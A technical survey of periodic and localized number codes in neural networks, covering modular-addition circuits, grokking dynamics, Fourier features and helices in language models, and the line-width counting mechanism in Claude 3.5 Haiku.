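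When the factor is small at one frequency, other frequencies can compensate. In the example with modulus 11, 2 and 7 are almost opposite at frequency 1, so the factor is 0.14 there, but the factor is 0.84 at frequency 4. Zhong and colleagues saw the same effect when they restricted the embeddings to selected circles. The pizza network reached 32.8% accuracy with one circle and 91.4% with three, while a clock network reached 100% with three. For single circles of the pizza network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%.

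Later work suggests that the two algorithms are closer than this implies. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, examined what enters each first-layer neuron before its ReLU. To a good approximation it is

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′)

If φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, a group of neurons with the same frequency receives only the sum of the two vectors, which fills a disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If φ and φ′ are unrelated, the group receives both angles separately, and its inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. The inputs don't form the clock algorithm's circle for a + b in either case.

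Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues analyzed a clock model and a pizza model published by Zhong and colleagues, and found the disc in both, with two dimensions explaining over 99% of the variance. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases matched about equally well with ordinary and with constant attention. Only an MLP that received the two embeddings side by side typically produced the torus. They conclude that the pure clock does not occur naturally.

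The evidence is strong for the inputs to the neurons. It would mean that in the clock networks, too, most of the multiplication takes place in the MLP and little in the attention heads. But the networks still differ in their outputs. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher value means that the correct logit depends less on the distance between a and b, Zhong and colleagues measured 0.17 for the pizza model and 0.85 for the clock model. So the difference may be one of degree. The code is periodic either way, since both accounts start from the same circles. The pizza circuit has also been used to argue that sparse autoencoders can misdescribe a mechanism.

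### Neurons that vote

How individual neurons add up to a correct answer is easiest to see in a network without attention. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained one with 512 neurons on all pairs of numbers modulo 23. Each neuron's input weights, plotted against the numbers 0 to 22, formed a cosine of a single frequency with some phase φ. Its output weights formed a cosine of the same frequency with phase 2φ. If squaring replaces the ReLU to simplify the mathematics, such a neuron contributes to the logit of answer c in proportion to

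cos²(w(a−b)/2) · [ cos(w(a+b−c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+c) + 4φ) ]

The first term in the brackets is largest for the correct answer. The other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase, so they cancel across a group of neurons with the same frequency and evenly spread phases. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote in which every voter is biased in a different direction.

The factor in front of the brackets is the same for the whole group, so it does not cancel. For 3 + 7 modulo 23, summing over all 11 frequencies and leaving out a common scale gives the correct answer, 10, a score of 10.5. The wrong answers 6 and 14, which are twice 3 and twice 7, score 4.75 each, and all others score −1. These two false peaks have the same cause as the pizza algorithm's trouble with opposite pairs. The correct answer still wins easily once the weights are large enough.

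He and colleagues also replaced the ReLU in the trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with x or x³, which change sign with their input. The network therefore depends on the part of the ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, which fits the pizza algorithm's use of an absolute value.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern for a generalized form of modular addition, where every neuron converges to a single frequency and the frequencies are about equally common.

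### How the frequencies form

A neuron's random starting weights contain every frequency. He et al. show that if these weights are small, each frequency in each neuron at first develops independently of the others. A frequency grows faster when it is already larger and when its output phase is closer to twice its input phase. Training also moves the phases toward this relationship, so a small initial advantage compounds until one frequency dominates. He et al. call this a lottery because the random starting weights largely determine which frequency dominates.

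This analysis starts by splitting the weights into waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the training data single out waves even without that starting assumption. For a fixed a, the table of correct answers shifts every b by a steps. Fourier waves are the patterns that change only in phase under all these shifts, much as in the argument for path integration. Early in training, each frequency therefore does not interact with the others.

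Wang and colleagues also find that weight decay acts as a threshold, and that neurons below it shrink away before any frequency takes over. They tested this with 10% of the training labels randomized. Without weight decay, the network memorized all the training examples, including the wrong ones, and scored 0% on new pairs. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it memorized the wrong labels but also generalized. At 0.0005 it generalized without memorizing the wrong labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

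However, training does not always produce single-frequency neurons. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, proves that a lone ReLU neuron trained without weight decay has a nonzero probability of switching off permanently with its weights spread equally over all frequencies. Because one neuron cannot solve the task, the result is weak evidence about large networks, but it rules out a general theorem that every neuron must end up with one frequency.

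The periodic circuit forms well before test loss improves. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, it grew between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while test loss barely moved. Test loss then fell suddenly as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

Yang (2026), in *Where Grokking Happens*, found that in two-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 47, attention already contributed more than the MLPs to performance on the training pairs when the networks had only memorised them. This is the opposite of the starting point predicted by the hypothesis Yang tested, that the MLPs memorise and attention takes over later. During the transition to generalization, the embeddings, attention and MLPs all became more useful for new pairs, by 0.85 to 1.01 bits per example. Yang concludes that generalization is a change of code within an existing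 circuit.

The number of frequencies a network learns, and which ones, depend on details of training. In *The Order Is The Message* (2026), changing the fixed order of the training examples changed the frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared two learning rules for networks that add modulo 31. Networks trained with standard backpropagation needed 6.7 frequencies on average to recover 95% of their accuracy, while those trained with an alternative rule called DFC needed 9.3.

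Architecture probably also affects how many frequencies a network uses. The network studied by He et al. used all 11 available frequencies, whereas the transformer studied by Nanda et al. used 5 of 56. In the first network, each neuron has its own input weights for every number, so it can learn a frequency independently of the other neurons. In the transformer, all neurons receive input from shared embeddings, and weight decay penalizes keeping a frequency in those embeddings if only a few neurons use it.

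### How far the comparison with grid cells goes

The groups of neurons in these networks are modules in the same sense as groups of grid cells. For example, Nanda and colleagues found a group of 44 neurons at frequency 14. Combining the groups resolves ambiguities in the same way as combining grid cell modules.

The periods of grid cells form a series of scales, but the periods in these networks do not. The main transformer has five periods: 8.1, 3.2, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.2. Two of them are nearly the same, which would be wasteful in a nested code. Four other networks, differing only in random seed, used three or four frequencies each. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

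The lack of scales follows from the task. If we relabel every number n as 14n mod 113, sums remain correct because 14a + 14b = 14(a + b), and no two numbers get the same label because 113 is prime. A wave of frequency 14 becomes a wave of frequency 1. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the task gives it no basis for favoring either labelling, and the distinction between "fine" and "coarse" frequencies is meaningless here.

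Modular addition also doesn't reward answers that are nearly right. If the correct answer is 37, the loss treats 38 as no better than 90. A rat is much better off misjudging its position by a centimetre than by a metre, so it matters which positions its code confuses. Modular addition doesn't explain the preferred periods in pretrained language models, such as 10 and 100, because all frequencies start out equal in that task.

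### A transformer that navigates

A closer parallel to grid cells requires a spatial task. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating Transformers to Models and Neural Representations of the Hippocampal Formation*, trained a modified transformer to move around two-dimensional environments and predict what it would encounter next. An agent that goes north, east, south and west is back where it started, so it should expect to see the same thing again, even if it has never taken the last step before. The environments had the same spatial structure but different arrangements of objects, so the network could carry over only the geometry of movement from one to the next.

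Whittington and colleagues made three changes to the transformer. Attention compared only position encodings, the vectors that mark where each observation belongs, and retrieved only the observations stored with them. The network could look up only earlier observations. And in place of the usual fixed encodings, it computed each new one from the last:

e(t+1) = σ( e(t) · W(action) )

Here σ is a nonlinear function, and W(action) is a matrix that the network learns for each direction of movement. After training, some units in the encodings were active at places that formed a lattice, like grid cells, and others were active in parallel stripes, like the band cells reported in rats.

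The third change contributed most to this result. It makes the network apply the same matrix for "north" wherever the agent is, which is close to the requirement that leads to Fourier features in theories of path integration. The usual encodings only count steps in a sequence, so they are the same for every route and cannot represent location. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learned path integration than about transformers in general.

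The same network also contained units that resemble place cells. One can describe attention as a layer of memory neurons, one for each stored observation. Each neuron's activity is the attention weight on its observation, and it is active when the current position encoding is similar to the stored one. The softmax turns these similarities into attention weights and exaggerates the differences between them, so each neuron responds only in a small area. When the agent enters a new environment, it stores new memories in different places, and the neurons' preferred locations change at random, much as those of many place cells do.

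These localized units arise when attention compares grid-like encodings and suppresses all but the best matches, so the learned position code does not need place-like tuning.

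## Periodic codes for numbers in language models

Language models learn numbers from text and, unlike networks trained only on modular addition, consistently favor periods that suit decimal notation. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of this in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", where neither number was above 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of new questions correctly.

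To see what each layer contributed, Zhou and colleagues multiplied its output by the matrix that normally turns the final vector into scores for the next token. Plotted against the candidate answers, these scores were roughly sums of a few waves. Some had short periods, mainly 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. (On whole numbers, a wave of period 2.5 repeats every 5 steps, so like a wave of period 5 it depends only on the remainder after division by 5.) For 15 + 93, for example, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers. Other waves had periods of up to 520 and raised the scores of all numbers near the correct answer, 108.

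The long periods carry the approximate size of the answer and the short periods carry the remainder, as in a nested code. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is only 0.007% lower at 107 and 109, so it distinguishes nearby numbers poorly. A wave of period 2 drops from its maximum to its minimum between 108 and 109, but it has the same value at 8 as at 108.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by filtering out either the long-period or the short-period waves, with the boundary at a period of about 10. Accuracy fell to 5.9% without the long periods and to 27.1% without the short ones. Without long periods in the MLP layers, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100, so it still got the last digit right. Without short periods in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

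The short periods came from pretraining. They were already present in the pretrained number embeddings, and they did not appear when Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from scratch. That model reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54.0% accuracy from scratch, but 100% with pretrained embeddings that stayed fixed during training.

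Some hand-designed number encoders also combine periodic features with a separate signal for the number's size. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes one that uses Fourier features, whose periods are powers of ten from 0.001 to 10¹², and a signal for the logarithm of the number's size.

### The generalized helix

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) lists three descriptions of number representations from other researchers, as circles, as a line, and as a helix that combines the two. Kantamneni and Tegmark, who described the helix, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that solves 80.5% of additions with two numbers from 0 to 99.

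After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for numbers had spectral peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The direction in which the vectors for 0 to 99 varied most was also roughly linear in the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the residual-stream vector for a number a as

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = ( a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) )

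The matrix C has one column for each of the nine functions, and each column is a direction in the residual stream. A single Fourier feature plus the linear term would trace an ordinary helix. Four Fourier features that share one linear term trace a generalized helix. One of the nine functions contributes nothing, since the sine of period 2 is zero at every integer.

To fit C at a given layer, they reduced the vectors to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. They then used linear regression to fit coefficients for the nine functions and mapped the result back to the full residual stream.

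Kantamneni and Tegmark's main test was activation patching with the helix fit. For comparison, they also patched in the whole original vector, the four circles without the linear term, the first nine principal components, and a polynomial with powers of *a* up to the ninth. The table shows how much each patch raised the score of the correct answer at the layer where it worked best.

| Task | Whole vector | Helix | Circles | Principal components | Polynomial |
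|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 (even a only) | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix achieves 86% of the effect of the whole vector, and the circles alone achieve 82%. The helix also works better than the first nine principal components, even though no nine-dimensional fit can reproduce the vectors more closely than those components do. This means the helix keeps more of what addition depends on.

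The principal components do better than the helix on three tasks: division by 5, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The number vectors must therefore contain something useful that the helix leaves out, which Kantamneni and Tegmark do not identify. On the division task, the helix does no better than the polynomial, which has no periodic part. Solving x − a = 0 only requires repeating a, yet even the principal components do much worse than the whole vector, so copying a number may use many more dimensions than adding it does.

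Several controls support the result for addition. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat PCA when Kantamneni and Tegmark patched in the other 20%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit arbitrary data. Deleting the helix directions from the residual stream hurt addition about as much as deleting the entire vector.

The evidence is weaker for period 100 than for the other periods. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose it partly because it was strong in the spectrum and partly because people count in base 10. But they fitted the helix on the numbers from 0 to 99, which cover only one repetition. The period-100 sine also overlaps with the linear term. In GPT-J, the main direction of variation jumps at 100, which suggests that three-digit numbers occupy a different part of the space.

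GPT-J's mistakes fit this periodic code. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too small and 27.9% were 10 too large. Two answers that differ by 10 have the same phase for periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the period-100 feature and the linear term separate them. Answers that were 10 too small were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which is evidence against missed carries as the explanation.

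A model could in principle add numbers with the linear term alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's number vectors. The line fit closely (R² = 0.997), but adding two points on it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% of them right. The remaining 0.3% of the variance is enough noise to make neighbouring numbers hard to tell apart.

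Models also encode the sum a + b as a helix. At some layers, on the last token of the prompt, patching with a nine-function helix for a + b worked better than patching with 27 principal components. The fit was weaker in Llama. Researchers disagree about whether models compute the sum with one general algorithm or, as Nikankin and colleagues argue, with a collection of heuristics in individual neurons.

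### Why a peak in the spectrum is not enough

Peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 also appear outside transformers. Fu and colleagues found them in the transformers Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, in newer recurrent designs such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in GloVe and FastText, older methods that assign each word a fixed vector. They also found them in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers more often.

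The paper calls this shared spectrum "spectral convergence" and distinguishes it from "geometric convergence", in which a linear probe can also separate numbers by their remainder. The LSTM described earlier showed only spectral convergence, since a probe could not read the last digit despite the large peak at period 10.

Their theorem explains how this can happen. Take the numbers from 0 to 999 and average the vectors of all numbers with the same last digit, which gives ten average vectors. Then

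spread of the ten averages = (power at period 10 and its harmonics) / 1000

The spread is the mean squared distance of the averages from their common centre, and the harmonics are the shorter periods that fit evenly into 10, such as 5, 2.5 and 2. If the power is zero, all ten averages coincide, and logistic regression, the kind of probe Fu and colleagues used, cannot separate the ten groups. But the power does not measure how far individual numbers lie from their group's average.

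Their proof uses a code with a single dimension:

e(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (number of tens in n)

Suppose A is 5 and B is 0.03. All numbers ending in 7 then lie between 35 and 38, and those ending in 8 start at 40, so a linear classifier can separate the ten groups perfectly. Now suppose B is 100. Then 37 moves to 335, 38 to 340 and 40 to 400, so the numbers lie in counting order and their last digits run from 0 to 9 repeatedly. A linear classifier can cut a line into at most ten intervals, one for each digit, and every long interval contains all ten digits about equally often, so the classifier's accuracy cannot exceed 10.9%. The power at period 10 and its harmonics is the same in both cases, because B shifts the averages of all ten groups by the same amount.

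In the LSTM, the vectors for numbers with the same last digit had 8,569 times more variance in their widest direction than in their narrowest. This uneven spread obscured the periodic signal. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, reduced the ratio to 1,048. The probe's score for the last digit then rose from about 0 (chance) to 39, still below the transformer's 85.

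Zhou and colleagues, and Kantamneni and Tegmark, based their findings on interventions on the activations as well as on spectra. Linear probes also support these findings. Fu and colleagues tested eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion), and the score for the last digit was above 99 in all of them.

Remainders that do not fit the decimal system were harder to decode. A probe for n mod 7 worked only in DeepSeek-V3, where it scored 84. A probe for n mod 3 scored 99.8 in Llama 3 8B but was at chance in GPT-2. So some models also learn periods that have no obvious connection to written digits.

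### Two ways to learn separable classes

The first way is to learn from ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers on 10 billion tokens of web text and removed one source of information at a time. The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 survived every change, but the probe scores did not:

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible at once | 77.2 |
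| Only one number visible at once | 45.0 |
| Only two tokens visible at once | 40.6 |
| Runs of numbers moved into unrelated text | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with the usual frequencies | about 0 |

The last row shows that number frequencies alone can produce the peaks. Separable classes require information about which words and other numbers each number occurs with, and no single source accounts for the full score. Replacing the optimizer Muon with the more common AdamW also lowered the transformer's score to 72.1, but slightly raised that of Mamba-2, a recurrent design.

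The second way is to train on addition with numbers that span several tokens. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits long numbers into pieces of up to three digits. In 123,456 + 700,800, the last pieces add up to 1,256, so the model has to output 256 and carry 1. Each piece of the answer therefore requires addition modulo 1000. Transformers trained from scratch on nine-digit addition reached nearly perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, with either optimizer.

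When every number and every sum fit into one token, the sums never wrapped around, and the scores stayed near chance. This may also explain why Zhou and colleagues found no short periods in the model they trained from scratch, since all their numbers were single tokens. The frequencies that appeared depended on the optimizer and the random seed.

The base of the number system determines which periods appear. Models trained on addition in base 15 learned remainders for 3, 5 and 15, instead of the 2, 5 and 10 learned in base 10. Models trained in base 16 learned none. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets the problem be split into smaller, independent ones when the base is a product of coprime factors greater than 1. This works for 10 (2 × 5) and 15 (3 × 5), but 16 has no such factors. The explanation fits all three results, though three bases are limited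 evidence.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how the split into periods 2 and 5 can be represented. It describes a two-layer transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers, with intermediate steps that were provided at first and gradually removed. Along the three main directions of variation in the model's final layer, the ten digits lay at the corners of a pentagonal prism. One pentagon held the even digits in the order 0, 4, 8, 2, 6, and the other held the odd digits, with 5 opposite 0 and 9 opposite 4. A digit's position around its pentagon is the period-5 feature, and the pentagon it belongs to is the period-2 feature. A model of the same size trained without the intermediate steps got less than 1% of the products right and showed no clear arrangement of digits.

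### How uniform the code is across models and layers

A model has only one embedding for each number, so a probe that identifies the exact number must work on numbers it was not trained on. To make this possible, the probe in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) assigns each candidate from 0 to 999 a fixed set of sine and cosine values, learns how to combine them, and picks the candidate whose combination best matches the embedding.

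This sinusoidal probe was almost perfectly accurate on nearly all the models tested, which came from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. It was more accurate than a linear probe and a probe based on binary digits. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on shuffled embeddings. However, a probe with this many waves could probably also decode some smooth, non-periodic codes. The better evidence for periodicity is that most of the embeddings had only a few strong frequencies.

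OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings hardly resembled waves, and the probe performed poorly on them, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic therefore does not require periodic embeddings. The model may still build a periodic code in later layers, which the test did not cover.

In the other models, deviations from the wave pattern seem to matter. The probe misread four embeddings in Llama 3 1B, those for 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted these to fit the pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%.

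In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), much the same group, followed the code into the later layers. They used a stricter probe, in which every dimension is a single wave with a learned frequency, phase and strength, and applied it to numbers in ordinary sentences from sources such as recipes and medical texts. Across six models, the probe was usually more than 90% accurate, except in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer of a Llama model also worked on the others, so the code changes little from layer to layer.

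Štefánik and colleagues call the representation almost perfectly universal, though "very common" would be safer. One of their arguments is that the 63 strongest frequencies are the same in all eight models they compared. But they chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, and they left out models above 30 billion parameters, such as OLMo 2 32B.

They also tested whether later layers use the pattern. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they moved its activations toward the wave pattern for the right one. With the best settings, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors.

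For numbers that span several tokens, the vector on the last token also contains the earlier pieces. The probe recovered the piece just before it with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) maps the vectors from which a model produces each digit of a long sum. They form ten groups, one per digit, and each group splits according to the carry. The map was made with UMAP, which flattens high-dimensional data into two dimensions and can distort distances, so it does not show whether the ten groups lie on a circle.

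### Months and weekdays in base 10

In Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors for the names of months and weekdays lie on circles in calendar order. *Arithmetic in the Wild* shows that the model finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway around the circle of months.

The researchers first looked for small subspaces of the residual stream, with at most 16 dimensions, that carried the inputs and the result. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, and in ordinary addition, the inputs came together in the same MLP, at layer 18 on the last token. A probe could not reliably find a circle for the resulting month or weekday there, and one appeared only in layers 22 to 25.

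Patching the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Patching the result for "six months after August" into an addition problem produced 14. The patched model gave different numbers for 3 and 15, although both correspond to March, so it had not yet reduced the sum to a month.

The sums had the same code as ordinary numbers. Probes trained only on addition found periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and these probes also revealed circles in the other three tasks. Changing the phases could change the answers. For example, when the task was to name the month four months after March, setting the phases to 6 instead of 7 should change the answer from July to June, and such changes generally worked. However, the new signals had to be ten times as strong as the originals, so the model may also use other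 features.

Within that MLP layer, addition depended mostly on 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the total. Without them, accuracy fell from 95% to 24%. With only these 28 active in the layer, it was 86%. Each neuron is active at regular intervals along the scale of sums and writes to the Fourier feature with the same period. Neurons that share a period form a module. The period-2 module has two neurons, and switching them off moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours.

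Patching a month question into an addition problem often raised the scores of both 14 and 114. All six periods divide 100 evenly, so the two numbers have the same phase in each. This is evidence, at least for Llama, that the code repeats every 100, which tests on the numbers 0 to 99 could not show. The researchers suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds because sums of months, weekdays or hours never get that large.

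The period of a code can therefore differ from the period of the quantity it represents. Working in base 10 adds a difficulty, since the model has to convert the sum back into a month and nothing in the code for the sum repeats after 12. For offsets of up to a year, Llama answers 82% of the month questions correctly, and most of its mistakes are on questions that run past December. With longer offsets, it often gets the sum right but the month wrong. When it gave a wrong answer to questions such as "twenty months after October", patching still recovered the correct sum, here 30, in 63% of cases. How the model converts sums into months is unknown, and these results come from only one model.

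## Localized tuning for position in a line of text

The clearest example of a localized code in a language model comes from counting characters. Models learn from many texts with a limited line width, such as emails, source code and scanned articles. To predict the newline character that ends each line, a model has to work out whether the next word still fits, but it receives only a list of tokens without their lengths.

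Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts when to break a line of text. In their main example, lines hold at most 50 characters, and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which uses 42 and leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with the space before it, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs 4 and fits.

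The task involves four quantities: the number of characters so far in the line (the character count), the line width, the difference between the two, and the length of the next word. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines. To test this ability systematically, Gurnee and colleagues removed the newlines from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Claude predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

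### Ten latents on one curve

Their dictionary was a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once, with 10 million latents. They plotted each latent's average activation against the character count and found ten with smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Each of the ten responds to one range of counts. On the word "called" in the example, two were active, with ranges of about 35 to 55 and 45 to 65. Activation falls off gradually at the edges of each range, so the second latent can respond slightly at 42.

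For most counts, two latents are active at once. The range of counts that activates each latent widens as the count increases, so the latents divide the end of a long line more coarsely than the beginning. Humans and other animals show a similar widening in how they perceive numbers.

Gurnee and colleagues then studied the residual stream without the dictionary. They averaged the layer-2 vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages trace a curve that looks like a helix, and in the next three the curve has a more complicated twist. When they rebuilt the vectors from the ten latents alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' decoder directions.

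The 95% figure applies to averages, and single tokens are noisier. After layer 1, a probe that chose among the 150 counts had a typical error of 5 characters. A simpler linear probe, which predicts the count as a single number, explained 98.5% of the variation in the count. If counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, that also means an error of about 5. An error that large would often make it impossible to tell whether a word fits, but the tuning becomes sharper over the next few layers.

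The linear probe's high score is compatible with the model representing the count along a curve, because the probe needs only one direction in which the curve advances steadily. Bends in other directions do not affect the score.

### Deleting and replacing the count

Two interventions tested whether the model uses this curve. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the curve's main directions from the residual stream at one early layer. The model's loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline. Deleting directions can also destroy unrelated information that shares them, but the small effect on other tokens suggests that little else was lost here.

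The second intervention was more precise. At the last two tokens of the aluminum example, the researchers subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average vector for another count, in three adjacent early layers. They kept the counts at the two tokens consistent with each other. Changing only the six-dimensional part of the vector was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is good evidence that later layers read the count from the curve, although it comes from a single prompt.

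Both interventions act on the subspace as a whole, so they support the curve and say little about the ten latents.

### How attention heads build the count

The count comes mainly from attention heads in the first two layers. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends only to the previous newline. After that, it spreads its attention over recent tokens. One head, for example, attends to the newline for about four tokens and then spreads its attention over the last four to eight. The amount of attention left on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head's output converts this estimate into characters, at about four per token, and corrects for tokens longer or shorter than average.

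Different attention heads stop attending to the newline at different points in the line of text. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added together. Five heads in that layer explain 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads in the first two layers explain 97%.

This account led to a way of disrupting the count. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line length, and this disrupted the newline prediction, which had a probability of 0.79 before the insertion. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it strongly were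 mostly code symbols or delimiters, and strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more.

### Boundary heads

To find how much room is left on the line, the model compares the character count at the current token with the line width. Each newline token encodes the width of the line it ends, using a separate curve with its own family of latents. The comparison happens in attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads.

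An attention head multiplies the current token's vector by a query matrix W_Q and each earlier token's vector by a key matrix W_K. The dot product of the two results is the attention score, which determines how strongly the head attends to the earlier token. If c(i) is the point for count i on one curve and w(k) is the point for width k on the other, the score is

score(i, k) = c(i)W_Q · w(k)W_K

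In a boundary head, the two matrices shift one curve along the other, so that the point for count i lines up with the point for width i + ε. The score is highest when ε characters remain. If ε is 10 and the line width is 50, the head would attend most strongly to the newline when the count is 40. The same head works for other widths because the shift is about the same all along the curve.

This is the rotation from path integration again, with a fixed step ε. If both curves were circles of period T, the score would be

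cos(2π(k − i − ε)/T)

A single circle long enough for 150 characters would be a poor detector, because a count 5 characters away from the best match would still score 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Additional dimensions let the curve bend more sharply, so the score falls faster. A one-dimensional code would not work, because the score would be the product of two numbers, which keeps growing with the count and has no peak where count and width match.

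The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous because it rises and then falls as the end of the line approaches. For example, the first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Claude resolves this ambiguity with sets of about three heads in the same layer, each with a different offset. The first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15.

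The output of each head is again almost one-dimensional. The three outputs add up to a curve in two dimensions, with the numbers of remaining characters evenly spaced along it. These two dimensions hold 92% of the variance of the averages for characters remaining. Deleting these dimensions had a large effect only on newlines, and replacing the value in the aluminum example changed the newline prediction.

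In the last step, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. In its late layers, these quantities lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, a classifier based on this boundary ranked a place with a newline above a place without one 91% of the time. Some of its errors occur because the model guesses the next word incorrectly.

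Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of line width, or what it does when the width varies within a document.

### How similar the latents are to place cells

Gurnee and colleagues liken the ten count latents to place cells and the latents for characters remaining to boundary cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular distance from a wall. They note that the analogies are not perfect.

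The latents respond to more than position. Three of them cover roughly the same range, from 20 to 45 characters, but the first is active at every line width, the second mainly in wide lines, and the third mainly near the end of a line. The similarity kernel shows ringing, meaning weak secondary peaks that an ideal localized code would not produce.

A more serious difference from place cells, which are part of the brain, is that latents are not part of the model. Sparse training might divide any smooth curve into ranges, even if nothing in the model is divided that way. Dictionaries of different sizes produced similar ranges, but they all used sparse training. Finding localized tuning in the model's own units would be stronger evidence.

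### The count in open models

Claude's weights are not public, so other researchers looked for the same curve in open models. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters per line and tested several model families. (In January, a month earlier, Sinii (2026), in *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold*, had posted a draft with placeholders instead of findings, so the two amount to one reproduction.)

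No size of GPT-2 predicted more than 19.7% of newlines correctly. Pythia 410M, though much smaller than the largest GPT-2, reached 63.8%, and the Gemma 2 models reached 71% to 78%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the amount of formatted text in the training data matters more than model size.

They also fitted a linear probe for the count at each layer. The table shows the layer where the probe worked best, the share of the variation it explained there, and the share of the variance among the average vectors that lay in three dimensions.

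| Model | Best layer | Variation explained by the probe | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 87% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 85% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 79% | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 74% | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 72% | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 49% | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 36% | 78.8% |

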